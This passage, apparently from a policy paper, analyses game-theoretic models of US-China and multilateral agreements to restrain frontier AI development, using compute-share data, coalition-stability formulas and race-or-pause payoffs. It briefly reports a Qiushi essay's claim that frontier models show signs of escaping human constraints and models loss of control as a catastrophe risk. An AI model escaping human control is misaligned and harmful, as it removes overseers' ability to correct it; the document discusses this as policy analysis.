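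The data are also incomplete. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because researchers can verify few of them and China discloses little, and lists of large sites have gaps in every country. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes an Epoch AI list of more than 60 sites, operating or under construction in July 2026, that together account for roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. China has three of the top 60. An unreported Chinese site would have to be very large to change this distribution. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

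The biggest gap between these figures and the models is that private firms own most of what the tables count as national. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are roughly equal in size, the Herfindahl index by company is about 0.12, the same as if eight or nine owners held equal shares. The models treat the United States as one decision-maker that chooses its contribution, but the government would have to get several rich, competing companies to hold back, by law or persuasion. Likewise, "China" in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* means companies based in mainland China, whether or not the state has any control over their chips.

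Those companies also disagree about restraint. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and its allies as arguing that frontier development needs speed limits, and that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, led the opposing camp, which holds that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to its own chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the main frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using 10 to 15 per cent. Much of the rest runs products such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. An agreement limited to frontier training would therefore restrict a minority of chips at first. But owners could move many of the other chips to frontier training, so verifying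 the agreement would mean monitoring those too.

### Models and researchers

Model releases are less concentrated than chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses an Epoch list of notable models, chosen by hand because they advanced the state of the art, were historically important or were heavily cited. In 2025 the United States released 50 of them, China 30, South Korea 5, and Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong one each. Out of 95 models in total, these counts give a Herfindahl index of about 0.38. The count is a flawed measure of capability because it gives a modest model the same weight as the most powerful one and counts a model with authors in two countries for both.

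Weighting models by their training compute removes the first flaw. Poleg does this with Epoch's database in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all training compute. The American share is harder to determine. Stanford HAI reports that American models use more compute than Chinese ones, but cautions that recent comparisons are uncertain because American developers have not disclosed their training compute. Industry produced about 92 per cent of the notable models, so private control is as marked for models as it is for chips.

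The distribution of talent has changed faster. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, covers the top fifth of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of this group with first degrees from China rose from 29 to 47 per cent, while the share with American first degrees fell from 20 to 18 per cent. More of the researchers with Chinese first degrees also stayed in China or returned. Across the whole group, the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 per cent, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent.

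Those figures are four years old and cover only people who publish, so they miss much of the work inside companies. Later evidence is consistent with them. Stanford HAI finds that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year. China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

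The United States leads China by at least 5 to 1 in compute, but its lead in the number of elite researchers working in the country was only about 1.5 to 1 in 2022. If governments restrict AI work under an agreement, large data centres stay where they were built, but researchers can emigrate to a country without the restrictions.

### What governments have said and done

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The signatories included the United States and China, as well as countries without a frontier model, such as Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

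American policy has since moved away from that position, though not consistently. On 21 September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe and said robots would not be attacking humans any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026). Later that month he and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

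The American public appears more worried than its president. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) mentions a poll in which 68 per cent backed a bill to slow AI down. The figure is second-hand and comes without the wording of the question, and support for the bill may have little to do with fear of catastrophe. Voters also had more local complaints, and according to Rhodium Group, the Democrats won the November midterm elections amid a backlash against data centre construction.

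In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who researches Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

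Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. They agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without settling what it means. At the same gathering, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders also wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

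So far these commitments require little of either country, since a channel for talks and a pledge about military decisions leave both free to train whatever AI systems they like. The guardrails could count as a contribution in the models' sense only if they oblige someone to give up development. The dispute over AI chips and export controls remains open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But the Shenzhen talks also covered tariffs, farm purchases and a trade truce that expires in January, which gives the two governments other things to exchange for restraint on AI.

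Public concern about AI varies widely between countries. In *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. The question covered AI in daily life, so the answers include worries about jobs and false information as well as disaster.

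Europe 2031 lists announced data centres of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, totalling almost 24 gigawatts. All six countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. These plans do not contradict the declaration, since a data centre need not train dangerous models. But they involve far more money than signing did, and they suggest that these governments worry at least as much about being left without AI as about the harm it might do.

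### Why stated concern is weak evidence of stakes

The simplest reason to doubt stated concern is that a state can voice it without acting on it. In the models, a state with high stakes shows it by contributing even without an agreement, but neither the United States nor China has publicly given up frontier development for global safety.

A state's position in the race can also explain what it says. China is behind in compute, so it would lose less than the United States from an agreement that slowed both, and such an agreement might help it catch up. Xi's call for coordination could therefore reflect worry about the danger or a wish to slow the leader. Trump's resistance to global rules could mean that his government thinks the danger is small, or that it sees the danger but has more to lose from restraint. Because stakes and capacity both affect what a state says, we can't tell from its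 statements alone which one explains them.

The prospect of side payments gives governments another reason to misrepresent their stakes. Under the payment schemes described earlier, states with high stakes usually pay and states with low stakes receive, so a government that hopes for payment has reason to sound indifferent. Sounding alarmed is more useful to a government that hopes to persuade a rival to hold back without having to pay it.

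Official positions also change faster than a state's stakes could. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but, after a change of president, refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley meeting, refused too, partly because it thought the Paris text said too little about national security. The United States objected to regulation, so a tally of signatures would have grouped together two governments with different objections.

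A further difficulty is that the models assume every state knows its own stakes. A government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely will act as though its stakes were low, even if its citizens would suffer as much as anyone else's. Its behaviour therefore depends on what it believes, but how much the world would gain from cooperation depends on its actual exposure.

A state's exposure to an AI catastrophe can be measured crudely by its population or its economic output. If a catastrophe would harm every person equally, the United States would have about 4 per cent of the world's exposure and China about 17 per cent. If the harm were mainly economic, the United States would have about a quarter and China again about 17 per cent. On either measure, the American share of exposure is far below the American share of compute, while China's share of exposure is at least as large as its share of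 compute on most of the counts above.

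## What the models predict with two dominant states

The example below uses twelve states with a total capacity of 100 to show how the mismatch between American compute and American exposure affects an agreement. The United States has 75, China has 15, and ten other states have 1 each. The results come from applying the contribution game to these states and are not estimates of what real governments would do.

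### From compute to capacity

The figures of 75 and 15 are Epoch AI's percentages for known clusters in May 2025. Splitting the remaining tenth equally among ten states is a simplification.

Compute is a natural stand-in for capacity because frontier development depends on it and outsiders can measure it. Epoch AI calls it a "critical input" to developing, training and running AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governing AI through compute is feasible because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can deny it to particular users, regulators can count it, and a few firms dominate its supply chain. Talent and ideas are much harder to count. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes only two states in its model of a ban on superintelligence because compute and talent are so concentrated. But its measure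 of the gap between the two states combines computing power with research progress and GDP.

The step from compute to capacity needs an assumption about cost. Suppose a state holds back by idling a fraction $f$ of its $K$ chips, and starts with the work it values least. The burden per chip then rises faster than the fraction idled. If it rises with the square, the total cost is proportional to $Kf^2/2$. The state's contribution is the number of chips it idles, $q = fK$, so the cost becomes

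$$\frac{K f^2}{2} = \frac{q^2}{2K}.$$

This is the cost term of the contribution game with $\beta = 1/K$, so capacity equals the number of chips. A state with five times as many chips can idle five times as many at the same marginal cost.

Diminishing returns to research also mean that the larger country gives up less with each chip it idles. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, one more chip in a country with five times the compute adds only 45 per cent as much to the pace as it would in the smaller country.

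However, a country's share of compute includes chips that an agreement would not restrict. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exempts safe, specialised uses of AI such as self-driving cars, and Epoch AI finds that frontier labs use less than half of the world's AI compute. The 5 to 1 ratio holds for frontier development only if both countries use about the same fraction of their chips for it.

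The stakes in the examples are invented. Only the ratios between them affect stability, so they need not add up to one.

### The range of stakes that holds a pact of two

Consider first an agreement between the United States and China alone, without side payments. A member stays if twice the other's capacity, divided by its own, is at least the square of the other's stakes divided by its own. For the United States, this means

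$$2 \times \frac{15}{75} = 0.4 \;\ge\; \left(\frac{\alpha_{China}}{\alpha_{US}}\right)^2,$$

so American stakes must be at least $1/\sqrt{0.4} = 1.58$ times China's. For China, it means

$$2 \times \frac{75}{15} = 10 \;\ge\; \left(\frac{\alpha_{US}}{\alpha_{China}}\right)^2,$$

so American stakes can be at most $\sqrt{10} = 3.16$ times China's.

Below this range, where equal stakes fall, the United States leaves. Above it, China does.

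The top of the range is always twice the bottom, but where the range lies depends on how one measures capacity. The table applies the same two conditions to several ratios.

| Measure of capacity | United States to China | American stakes must be at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite AI researchers working in each country, 2022 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.87 times China's | 1.73 times |
| Research pace, if four times the compute doubles it | 2.2 to 1 | 1.06 | 2.11 |
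| Known clusters, May 2025 | 5 to 1 | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| Compute added since 2022 | 7.2 to 1 | 1.90 | 3.79 |
| Compute owned by each country's companies, end of 2025 | about 13 to 1 | 2.55 | 5.10 |

Two states with equal stakes could keep a pact without payments if capacity followed the distribution of researchers, but not if it followed any of the measures based on compute. The more of the world's chips the United States holds, the more it has to care about the danger, relative to China, for the pact to last.

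Given the cluster figures, the previous section's crude measures of exposure suggest that the United States would leave an unpaid pact. Measured by economic output, it has about 1.5 times as much to lose as China, just short of the 1.58 needed for it to stay. Measured by population, it has only about a quarter as much to lose.

The ratio of capacities can also change while stakes stay the same. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 range from 3:1 to 17:1. For the pact to hold, American stakes would have to be between 1.22 and 2.45 times China's at 3:1, and between 2.92 and 5.83 times at 17:1. The ranges do not overlap, so no ratio of stakes would hold the pact together in both scenarios. Export controls strongly affect which scenario occurs, so they could undo an unpaid pact even if both governments kept to its terms.

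### A payment from China to the United States

When the stakes fall outside the range, a payment can keep the pact together. For example, suppose each country has stakes of 1, and $b$ and $c$ are also 1. Dividing both capacities by 15 makes them 5 and 1 and changes only the units. Each country then contributes its capacity when alone and twice its capacity in the pact.

| | No agreement | Pact | Change |
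|---|---|---|---|
| American contribution | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Chinese contribution | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Benefit to each country | 6 | 12 | +6 |
| American cost | 2.5 | 10 | +7.5 |
| Chinese cost | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 |
| American payoff | 3.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Chinese payoff | 5.5 | 10 | +4.5 |

Without a payment, the pact would leave the United States 1.5 worse off and China 4.5 better off than no agreement. Any payment from China to the United States between 1.5 and 4.5 makes both countries at least as well off inside the pact as outside it. A payment of 3 would divide the gain equally, leaving each country 1.5 better off.

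Even the smallest sufficient payment doubles the burden of the pact on China, because its own extra restraint already costs it 1.5. China would still come out 3 ahead, so the pact survives even if rivalry leads it to count each dollar that reaches the United States as a loss of up to three dollars to itself.

The United States would receive the payment, even though it is the richer country, because it would do five sixths of the restraining and China would get half of the benefit. The model does not include wealth.

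### Adding ten other states

The ten other states together hold only a tenth of the capacity. Suppose side payments are possible and the two leaders have stakes of 3 each. Each of the ten others has stakes of 0.1 in one case and 0.3 in the other.

Payments can keep all twelve states in the coalition if the coalition surplus is not negative. The surplus formula multiplies each member's capacity by a term that, in units of $b^2/2c$, equals twice the sum of the other members' squared stakes, minus the square of their combined stakes.

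When the ten small states have stakes of 0.1 each, the bracket for the United States is 2.2. The other states' squared stakes are 9 for China and 0.01 for each small state, which sum to 9.1 and double to 18.2. Their stakes add up to 4, and subtracting the square of that, 16, leaves 2.2. The remaining terms are calculated the same way.

| Member | Capacity | Bracket, small stakes of 0.1 | Bracket times capacity | Bracket, small stakes of 0.3 | Bracket times capacity |
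|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 2.2 | 165 | −16.2 | −1,215 |
| China | 15 | 2.2 | 33 | −16.2 | −243 |
| Ten others together | 10 | −11.43 | −114.3 | −38.07 | −380.7 |
| Coalition surplus | | | 83.7 | | −1,838.7 |

Payments can hold all twelve states together when each small state has stakes of 0.1, but not when each has stakes of 0.3. The surplus reaches zero at stakes of about 0.11, where the ten small states together have less than a sixth of the world's stakes.

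So the agreement becomes harder to hold when more states care about its success. Whether each member stays depends on how much it would gain by leaving compared with how much it would lose. When small states join, the leaders take the newcomers' stakes into account and contribute more. If each small state has stakes of 0.3, the other members' stakes that the United States takes into account rise from 3 to 6. Its saving from leaving grows with the square of that number, so it quadruples from 675 to 2,700.

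The newcomers have little to lose by leaving. If one left, the United States would cut its contribution by 75 × 0.3, and a state with stakes of 0.3 would lose only 0.3 for each unit cut. If China left, the cut would be ten times as large and China would lose ten times as much for each unit, so its total loss would be a hundred times that of a small state. Ten small states with the same combined stakes as China therefore have, in total, only a tenth as much reason to stay.

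The next table gives what each state would gain by staying in the coalition of twelve, compared with leaving it, before any payments.

| Member | Small stakes of 0.1 | Small stakes of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −750 | −2,250 |
| China | +1,290 | +990 |
| Each of the ten others | −45.6 | −57.9 |

In both cases China is the only state that would stay without being paid. At small stakes of 0.1, it would have to pay 750 to the United States and about 46 to each of the other ten, and would keep 84 of its gain of 1,290. If China counted each dollar paid as a loss of more than about 1.07 dollars, the coalition would break up. The pact of two would survive a loss of up to three dollars per dollar paid, so rivalry would break up a large coalition much more easily than a small one.

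The surplus falls gradually. With stakes of 3 each, the two leaders alone have a surplus of 810, and each small state that joins reduces it.

| Small states in the coalition | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus, small stakes of 0.1 | 810 | 700 | 572 | 502 | 84 |
| Surplus, small stakes of 0.3 | 810 | 479 | 53 | −197 | −1,839 |

At small stakes of 0.3, payments can hold together the two leaders and any four of the other states. That coalition of six closes 81 per cent of the gap in the world's payoff between no agreement and full cooperation, while the two leaders alone would close 61 per cent. Failing to hold all twelve together is therefore not disastrous in this example, though six of the ten small states stay outside and benefit while giving up almost nothing.

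Unequal capacity helps hold the coalition in the example together, though it would not if stakes were equal. Finus and McGinty show that when all $m$ members have the same capacity, payments can hold them together only if the Herfindahl index of their stakes is at least $(m-2)/(2m-3)$. For twelve members this is 0.476. At small stakes of 0.1, the index is only 0.369, so payments could not hold together twelve states of equal capacity. This coalition holds because the United States and China, whose brackets are positive, have 90 per cent of the capacity, and the small states, whose brackets are negative, have only 10 per cent.

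### Who joins without being paid

Without payments, the small states would have to join voluntarily. Suppose American stakes are 4 and Chinese stakes are 2, which is within the range where the two would keep a pact voluntarily. A small state considering joining weighs the extra restraint it would have to take on against the extra restraint its entry would bring from the leaders. By the stability condition, a state with stakes $a$ joins voluntarily only if its capacity is at most $5a^2$.

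At stakes of 0.1, the limit is 0.05, a twentieth of each small state's capacity in the example. Halving the stakes cuts the limit to a quarter, so a state with low stakes joins freely only if it has almost no capacity to restrain. Its membership then adds nothing directly to the total, but it leads the United States to contribute another 7.5 units and China another 1.5 on its behalf.

Five such states could join, but a sixth would make the United States leave. A state with more at stake is a better member. With stakes of 0.5, a state of capacity 1 would join freely and the leaders would stay, but a second such state would make the United States leave.

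An open invitation to sign would thus attract mainly governments with nothing to give up. In the model, their signatures are harmful if they commit the leaders to do more than the leaders would do for each other, and otherwise harmless.

### If restraint costs the leader more

All of this assumes that a state with a large stock of chips has a large capacity to hold back. One could argue instead that the leader finds restraint hardest because it has the most to give up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) supports that view. It studies AI chips with built-in devices that can prove or enforce how their owners use them. The devices could guarantee that no state gets too far ahead, for example by capping training compute. The paper argues that states poised to benefit from getting ahead would lose a great deal by accepting such guarantees, and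 that leading states would much prefer to keep their lead and promise only that their AI will not threaten other states' security.

Both views can follow from the same cost function. A state that idles a fraction $f$ of its $K$ chips bears a cost of $Kf^2/2$. If the danger falls with each chip idled, the contribution is $fK$ and capacity is $K$, as before. But the danger may instead depend on how far each country slows its programme, so that a 10 per cent slowdown in China reduces it as much as a 10 per cent slowdown in the United States. Then the contribution is $f$, the cost slope $\beta$ is $K$, and capacity is $1/K$, which makes American capacity a fifth of China's.

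With capacities of 1 and 5, the conditions for a pair require American stakes to be between 0.32 and 0.63 times China's. With equal stakes, China now leaves. The United States would gain 4.5 from the pact and China would lose 1.5, so the United States has to pay China.

The table gives what each country would gain by staying in the pact, before payments, when China's stakes are 1.

| American stakes | Capacity 5 to 1: United States | Capacity 5 to 1: China | Capacity 1 to 5: United States | Capacity 1 to 5: China |
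|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2.44 | +4.97 | −0.19 | +0.84 |
| 0.5 | −2.25 | +4.88 | +0.75 | +0.38 |
| 1 | −1.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | +3.88 | +10.75 | −4.63 |
| 2 | +1.5 | +3 | +19.5 | −9 |
| 4 | +13.5 | −3 | +79.5 | −39 |

Under either mapping of capacity, the two gains in every row add up to more than zero, so a suitable payment can always hold the pair together. The pair needs a payment under both mappings when stakes are equal, and also at the two crude measures of exposure, 0.25 for population and 1.5 for output. These are the model's safest conclusions about the two countries.

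It is far less certain which government would pay. When the ratio of stakes is between 0.63 and 1.58, the United States needs payment if capacity follows compute, and China needs it if that mapping is reversed. The pact holds without payments from 1.58 to 3.16 under one mapping and from 0.32 to 0.63 under the other, so no ratio works under both. Without knowing which mapping is right, we can't tell from the size of the American lead which government is more likely to leave the pact.

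The truth may lie between the two, because a country with a large programme can spare more chips but also loses more by slowing down, and these effects could partly cancel. If the two states' capacities were then within a factor of two of each other, a pact with equal stakes would hold without any payment.

For the small states, a literal reversal gives absurd results. Each would have 75 times the capacity of the United States because it has 1/75 as many chips. In units where American capacity is 1, the surplus of the twelve-state coalition at small stakes of 0.1 would fall to about −8,560, and payments could no longer hold it together. But a state that does hardly any frontier development has almost nothing to slow, so it is more sensible to give the small states no capacity under this mapping.

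The other states' terms then drop out of the surplus, leaving only the brackets for the United States and China. These brackets depend only on stakes. They are positive at small stakes of 0.1, change sign at about 0.13, and are negative at 0.3, whichever leader has the larger capacity. So the finding that many small, interested states weaken the agreement does not depend on the direction of the mapping, as long as those states have little to restrain.

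### When restraint does not add up

Under the reversed mapping, the pact that maximises joint payoff at equal stakes has China slow its programme five times as much as the United States, because China gives up less by slowing. This is implausible because China's extra restraint would have to make up for American haste, and it would not do so if one unrestrained programme could cause a catastrophe.

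Some goods depend entirely on the smallest contribution, the extreme alternative to goods for which contributions add up. Caparrós and Finus (2016) study agreements on such goods, and give money-laundering rules, migration policy and biodiversity conservation as examples. Identical states need no agreement to coordinate, but when states differ, cooperation would help and fails without side payments. With well-designed payments, differences between states may make cooperation easier, and the grand coalition can be stable.

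Suppose that American and Chinese restraint work like this, with stakes of 1 each and capacities of 1 and 5. The United States would prefer that both adopt a restraint level of 1, and China would prefer 5. Without an agreement the level is 1, since China gains nothing by slowing more than the United States does. The level that maximises their joint payoff is about 1.67. Moving there would lower the American payoff from 0.5 to 0.28 and raise China's from 0.9 to 1.39. China would have to pay the United States at least 0.22 to cover its loss, and would gain from the agreement if it paid less than 0.49.

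When contributions were added together, the same stakes and capacities led to a payment from the United States to China. The direction of payment therefore depends on how each country's restraint affects the shared danger, as well as on how capacity is mapped. Both cases require a payment, but the two leaders' compute and stakes alone do not determine the payment between them.

Restraint by one country can raise the global chance of catastrophe. In the simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own programme from 75 to 65 per cent. But if the follower keeps racing, the rule raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. A rule that makes the leader's researchers work with an older model lowers the danger from the leader's programme to 68 per cent but raises the global chance to 87 per cent. Both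 rules slow the leader only once AI is already very capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

In one case in the simulation, restraint by the leader reduces risk only up to a point. At full speed, the leader puts half of its compute into making its AI more capable. If it cuts that share to 2.5 per cent and leaves its safety research unchanged, the global chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 57 per cent. If it cuts further, to 0.85 per cent, the chance rises to 72 per cent. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they contradict the contribution game's assumption that every extra unit of restraint helps everyone by the same amount.

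This objection does not count against an agreement when restraint by either country is worthless unless the other joins in. A country that left the pact would then lose all of its partner's restraint, because the partner would have no reason to continue, whereas in the contribution game the partner would still do what suited it alone. With the earlier capacities of 5 and 1 and equal stakes, the United States gets 2 and China gets 10 in the pact, and both get nothing if either leaves. Neither leaves, so no payment is necessary.

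The range of stakes over which the pact would hold without payments also widens. With capacity in proportion to compute, American stakes could be between 0.71 and 11 times China's, instead of between 1.58 and 3.16 times. With reversed capacity, they could be between 0.09 and 1.4 times China's. The two ranges now overlap, and both include equal stakes.

How far this applies to AI depends on how long the leader can pause alone. In the same simulation, a pause by the leader alone works nearly as well as a joint one for up to twelve months. After that the follower would overtake it, so both countries would have to pause for longer than that.

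## Leader and laggard: when capability is a prize

The contribution game leaves out one of the main reasons states develop AI, which is to be ahead of other states. In the game, a state gains from others' restraint only because the world becomes safer. A government that wants to lead also gains because a rival that holds back is easier to beat. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) could turn today's anarchy among states into a hierarchy. Leadership of that kind is a prize because only one state can have it.

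### When cooperation harms outsiders

A free-rider benefits from an agreement it has not joined. Finus and McGinty call the contribution game a positive-externality game because outsiders' payoffs rise each time the coalition grows. When states compete for a prize, a growing coalition can hurt outsiders instead. If several states pool their chips and researchers to reach superintelligence first, every state outside the group becomes less likely to win.

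Weikard found that when cooperation harms outsiders and members share their gains by the optimal rule, the only stable coalition is the one that includes every state. The result also requires that every newcomer raise the coalition's total payoff by at least what the newcomer was getting outside.

This holds because any coalition can be built one state at a time, with each newcomer adding at least what it was getting as an outsider just before it joined. Outsiders do worse against larger coalitions, and the coalition each newcomer faced before joining was no larger than the one it would face if it left at the end. So each newcomer adds at least its free-rider payoff. The coalition surplus is therefore never negative, and any outsider can join without loss until none are left.

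Suppose three equal states compete for a prize worth 12. If each competes alone, it wins a third of the time and spends 2 on the race, which leaves it with 2. If two team up, they win five times in six and spend 1 between them, so they get 9 together and the outsider gets 0. If all three join, nobody needs to race and each gets 4. The outsider therefore gains by joining, and no single member gains by leaving the full group.

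But each of the two partners was getting 4.5, so they would rather have kept the third state out. Weikard's result depends on open membership, which a group trying to win a prize has little reason to offer. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against one such strategy, in which a coalition of democracies builds superintelligence before its rivals. The strategy makes sense only if China stays outside.

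The result also does not cover a group that agrees to hold back. Outsiders then gain from both a safer world and fewer competitors. A prize therefore makes it more tempting to stay out of an agreement on restraint or to cheat on one.

### Two states and a capability gap

Roussel and colleagues combine the prize and the danger in one game. Two states decide once, at the same time, whether to race for superintelligence or to pause. One of them then wins. If the winner raced, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, a catastrophe for both states. If it paused, it wins safely. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 per cent after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

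A safe win is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. At $W=1$ the loser gets nothing. Losing control costs each state $C$, which can be larger than 1. The expected payoff of state $i$ facing state $j$ is

$$p_i\,[\,s_i-(1-s_i)C\,]+(1-p_i)\,[\,s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C\,]$$

where $p_i$ is its chance of winning and $s$ is a state's safety level, 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races.

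If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the capability gap and $\sigma$ is what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. They describe $\sigma$ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But one state always wins in the formula, so in practice $\sigma$ measures how easily luck can overturn a lead. A state that races while the other pauses does as well as if it had 0.15 more capability.

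Consider a state whose rival is pausing. By racing, it raises its chance of winning from $p$ to some higher $p^R$, and each unit of extra chance is worth $W$. But 15 per cent of its wins now end in catastrophe, and each of those costs it the 1 it would have had, plus $C$. So it pauses if

$$0.15\,p^R\,(1+C)\;\ge\;W\,(p^R-p).$$

The table gives the results when the winner takes everything ($W=1$) and uncertainty is low ($\sigma=0.1$).

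| State | Chance of winning if both pause | Chance if it alone races | Pauses if its rival pauses when C is at least | Pauses even if its rival races when C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either state, no gap | 50% | 82% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | 88% | 97% | 0 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | 12% | 38% | 3.56 | 16.4 |

At parity, each state pauses if the other does, provided that losing control is at least 1.59 times as bad as winning is good ($C \geq 1.59$). At a capability gap of 0.2, the leader would pause alongside the laggard at any positive $C$, because racing would add only 9 percentage points to its chance of winning and create a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The laggard is the holdout, because racing would triple its chance of winning and cause a catastrophe less than 6 per cent of the time. It would pause with the leader only if $C$ were at least 3.56, a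 threshold that rises with the gap but never passes 4.18.

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible outcomes, which they call worlds. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", both would pause if each expected the other to, and both would race otherwise. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause.

| Outcome | No gap | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
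| Preemption | C below 1.59 | C below 1.35 |
| Trust | C from 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | C from 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | C above 8.86 | C above 3.56 |

A gap raises the $C$ at which a joint pause first becomes stable from 1.59 to 3.56. But above that level the two states no longer have to trust each other, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. By the formulas, Trust disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13.

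These thresholds depend on the other assumptions. If losing is less disastrous ($W=0.7$), the laggard's threshold at a gap of 0.2 falls from 3.56 to 2.19. If luck plays a larger part ($\sigma=0.2$), the threshold falls to 1.57. If racing carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, it rises to 5.93, even though in this model a less risky race also brings a smaller gain in speed. Roussel and colleagues do not say how to convert a ratio of chips into a value of $\Delta$, so a gap of 0.2 is best read as an 88 per cent chance of winning.

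They argue that $C$ is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Most of this evidence shows how much people worry about a disaster, not how a government would weigh it against defeat by a rival.

### Preserving the lead or levelling it

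*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the 2025 paper by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, points to the opposite holdout. In its model, a treaty is worth 1 to each state, however far ahead either was before. Winning the race is worth somewhat more than 1, and losing is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. A state joins if

$$U(W)\times(1-P(\text{doom}))\times\text{its chance of winning}\;<\;1$$

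where $U(W)$ is the value of winning and $P(\text{doom})$ is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe.

With their example values of 1.5 and 10 per cent, a state joins only if its chance of winning is below 74 per cent. A leader with an 80 per cent chance would expect 1.08 from the race, so it would refuse. Aarne and Petrie think such a leader might still join under other plausible values. For instance, a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe would be enough. They also note that the laggard could offer concessions. The laggard expects only 0.27 from a race, so it would gain 0.73 from the treaty, while the leader needs only 0.08 more to join.

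The two papers disagree because they assume different agreements. In Roussel and colleagues' game, both states carry on slowly and safely during a pause, and the leader still wins 88 per cent of the time. Aarne and Petrie's treaty gives both states the same payoff, so the leader gives up its advantage by signing.

Changing that one assumption in Roussel and colleagues' game reverses the result. Suppose the gap is still 0.2, but a joint pause now gives each state an equal chance of winning.

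| What the pause does to the lead | Leader's chance of winning in the pause | Leader pauses if C is at least | Laggard pauses if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves it | 88% | 0 | 3.56 |
| Levels it | 50% | 2.23 | 0 |

If losing control is as bad as winning is good ($C=1$), neither the agreement that preserves the lead nor the one that levels it holds. An agreement that left the leader with between 68 and 74 per cent of the prize would hold, because neither state could then do better by racing. A stable division exists whenever $C$ is at least 0.72, well below the threshold for either of the other agreements. The leader has to make side payments to the laggard to reach such a division if the agreement preserves the lead, and the laggard has to pay the leader if it levels the lead.

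This differs from the contribution game, in which the United States was the more likely of the two to leave at equal stakes because it contributed most of the restraint. When capability is a prize, how much the leader sacrifices depends on whether it still expects to win afterwards.

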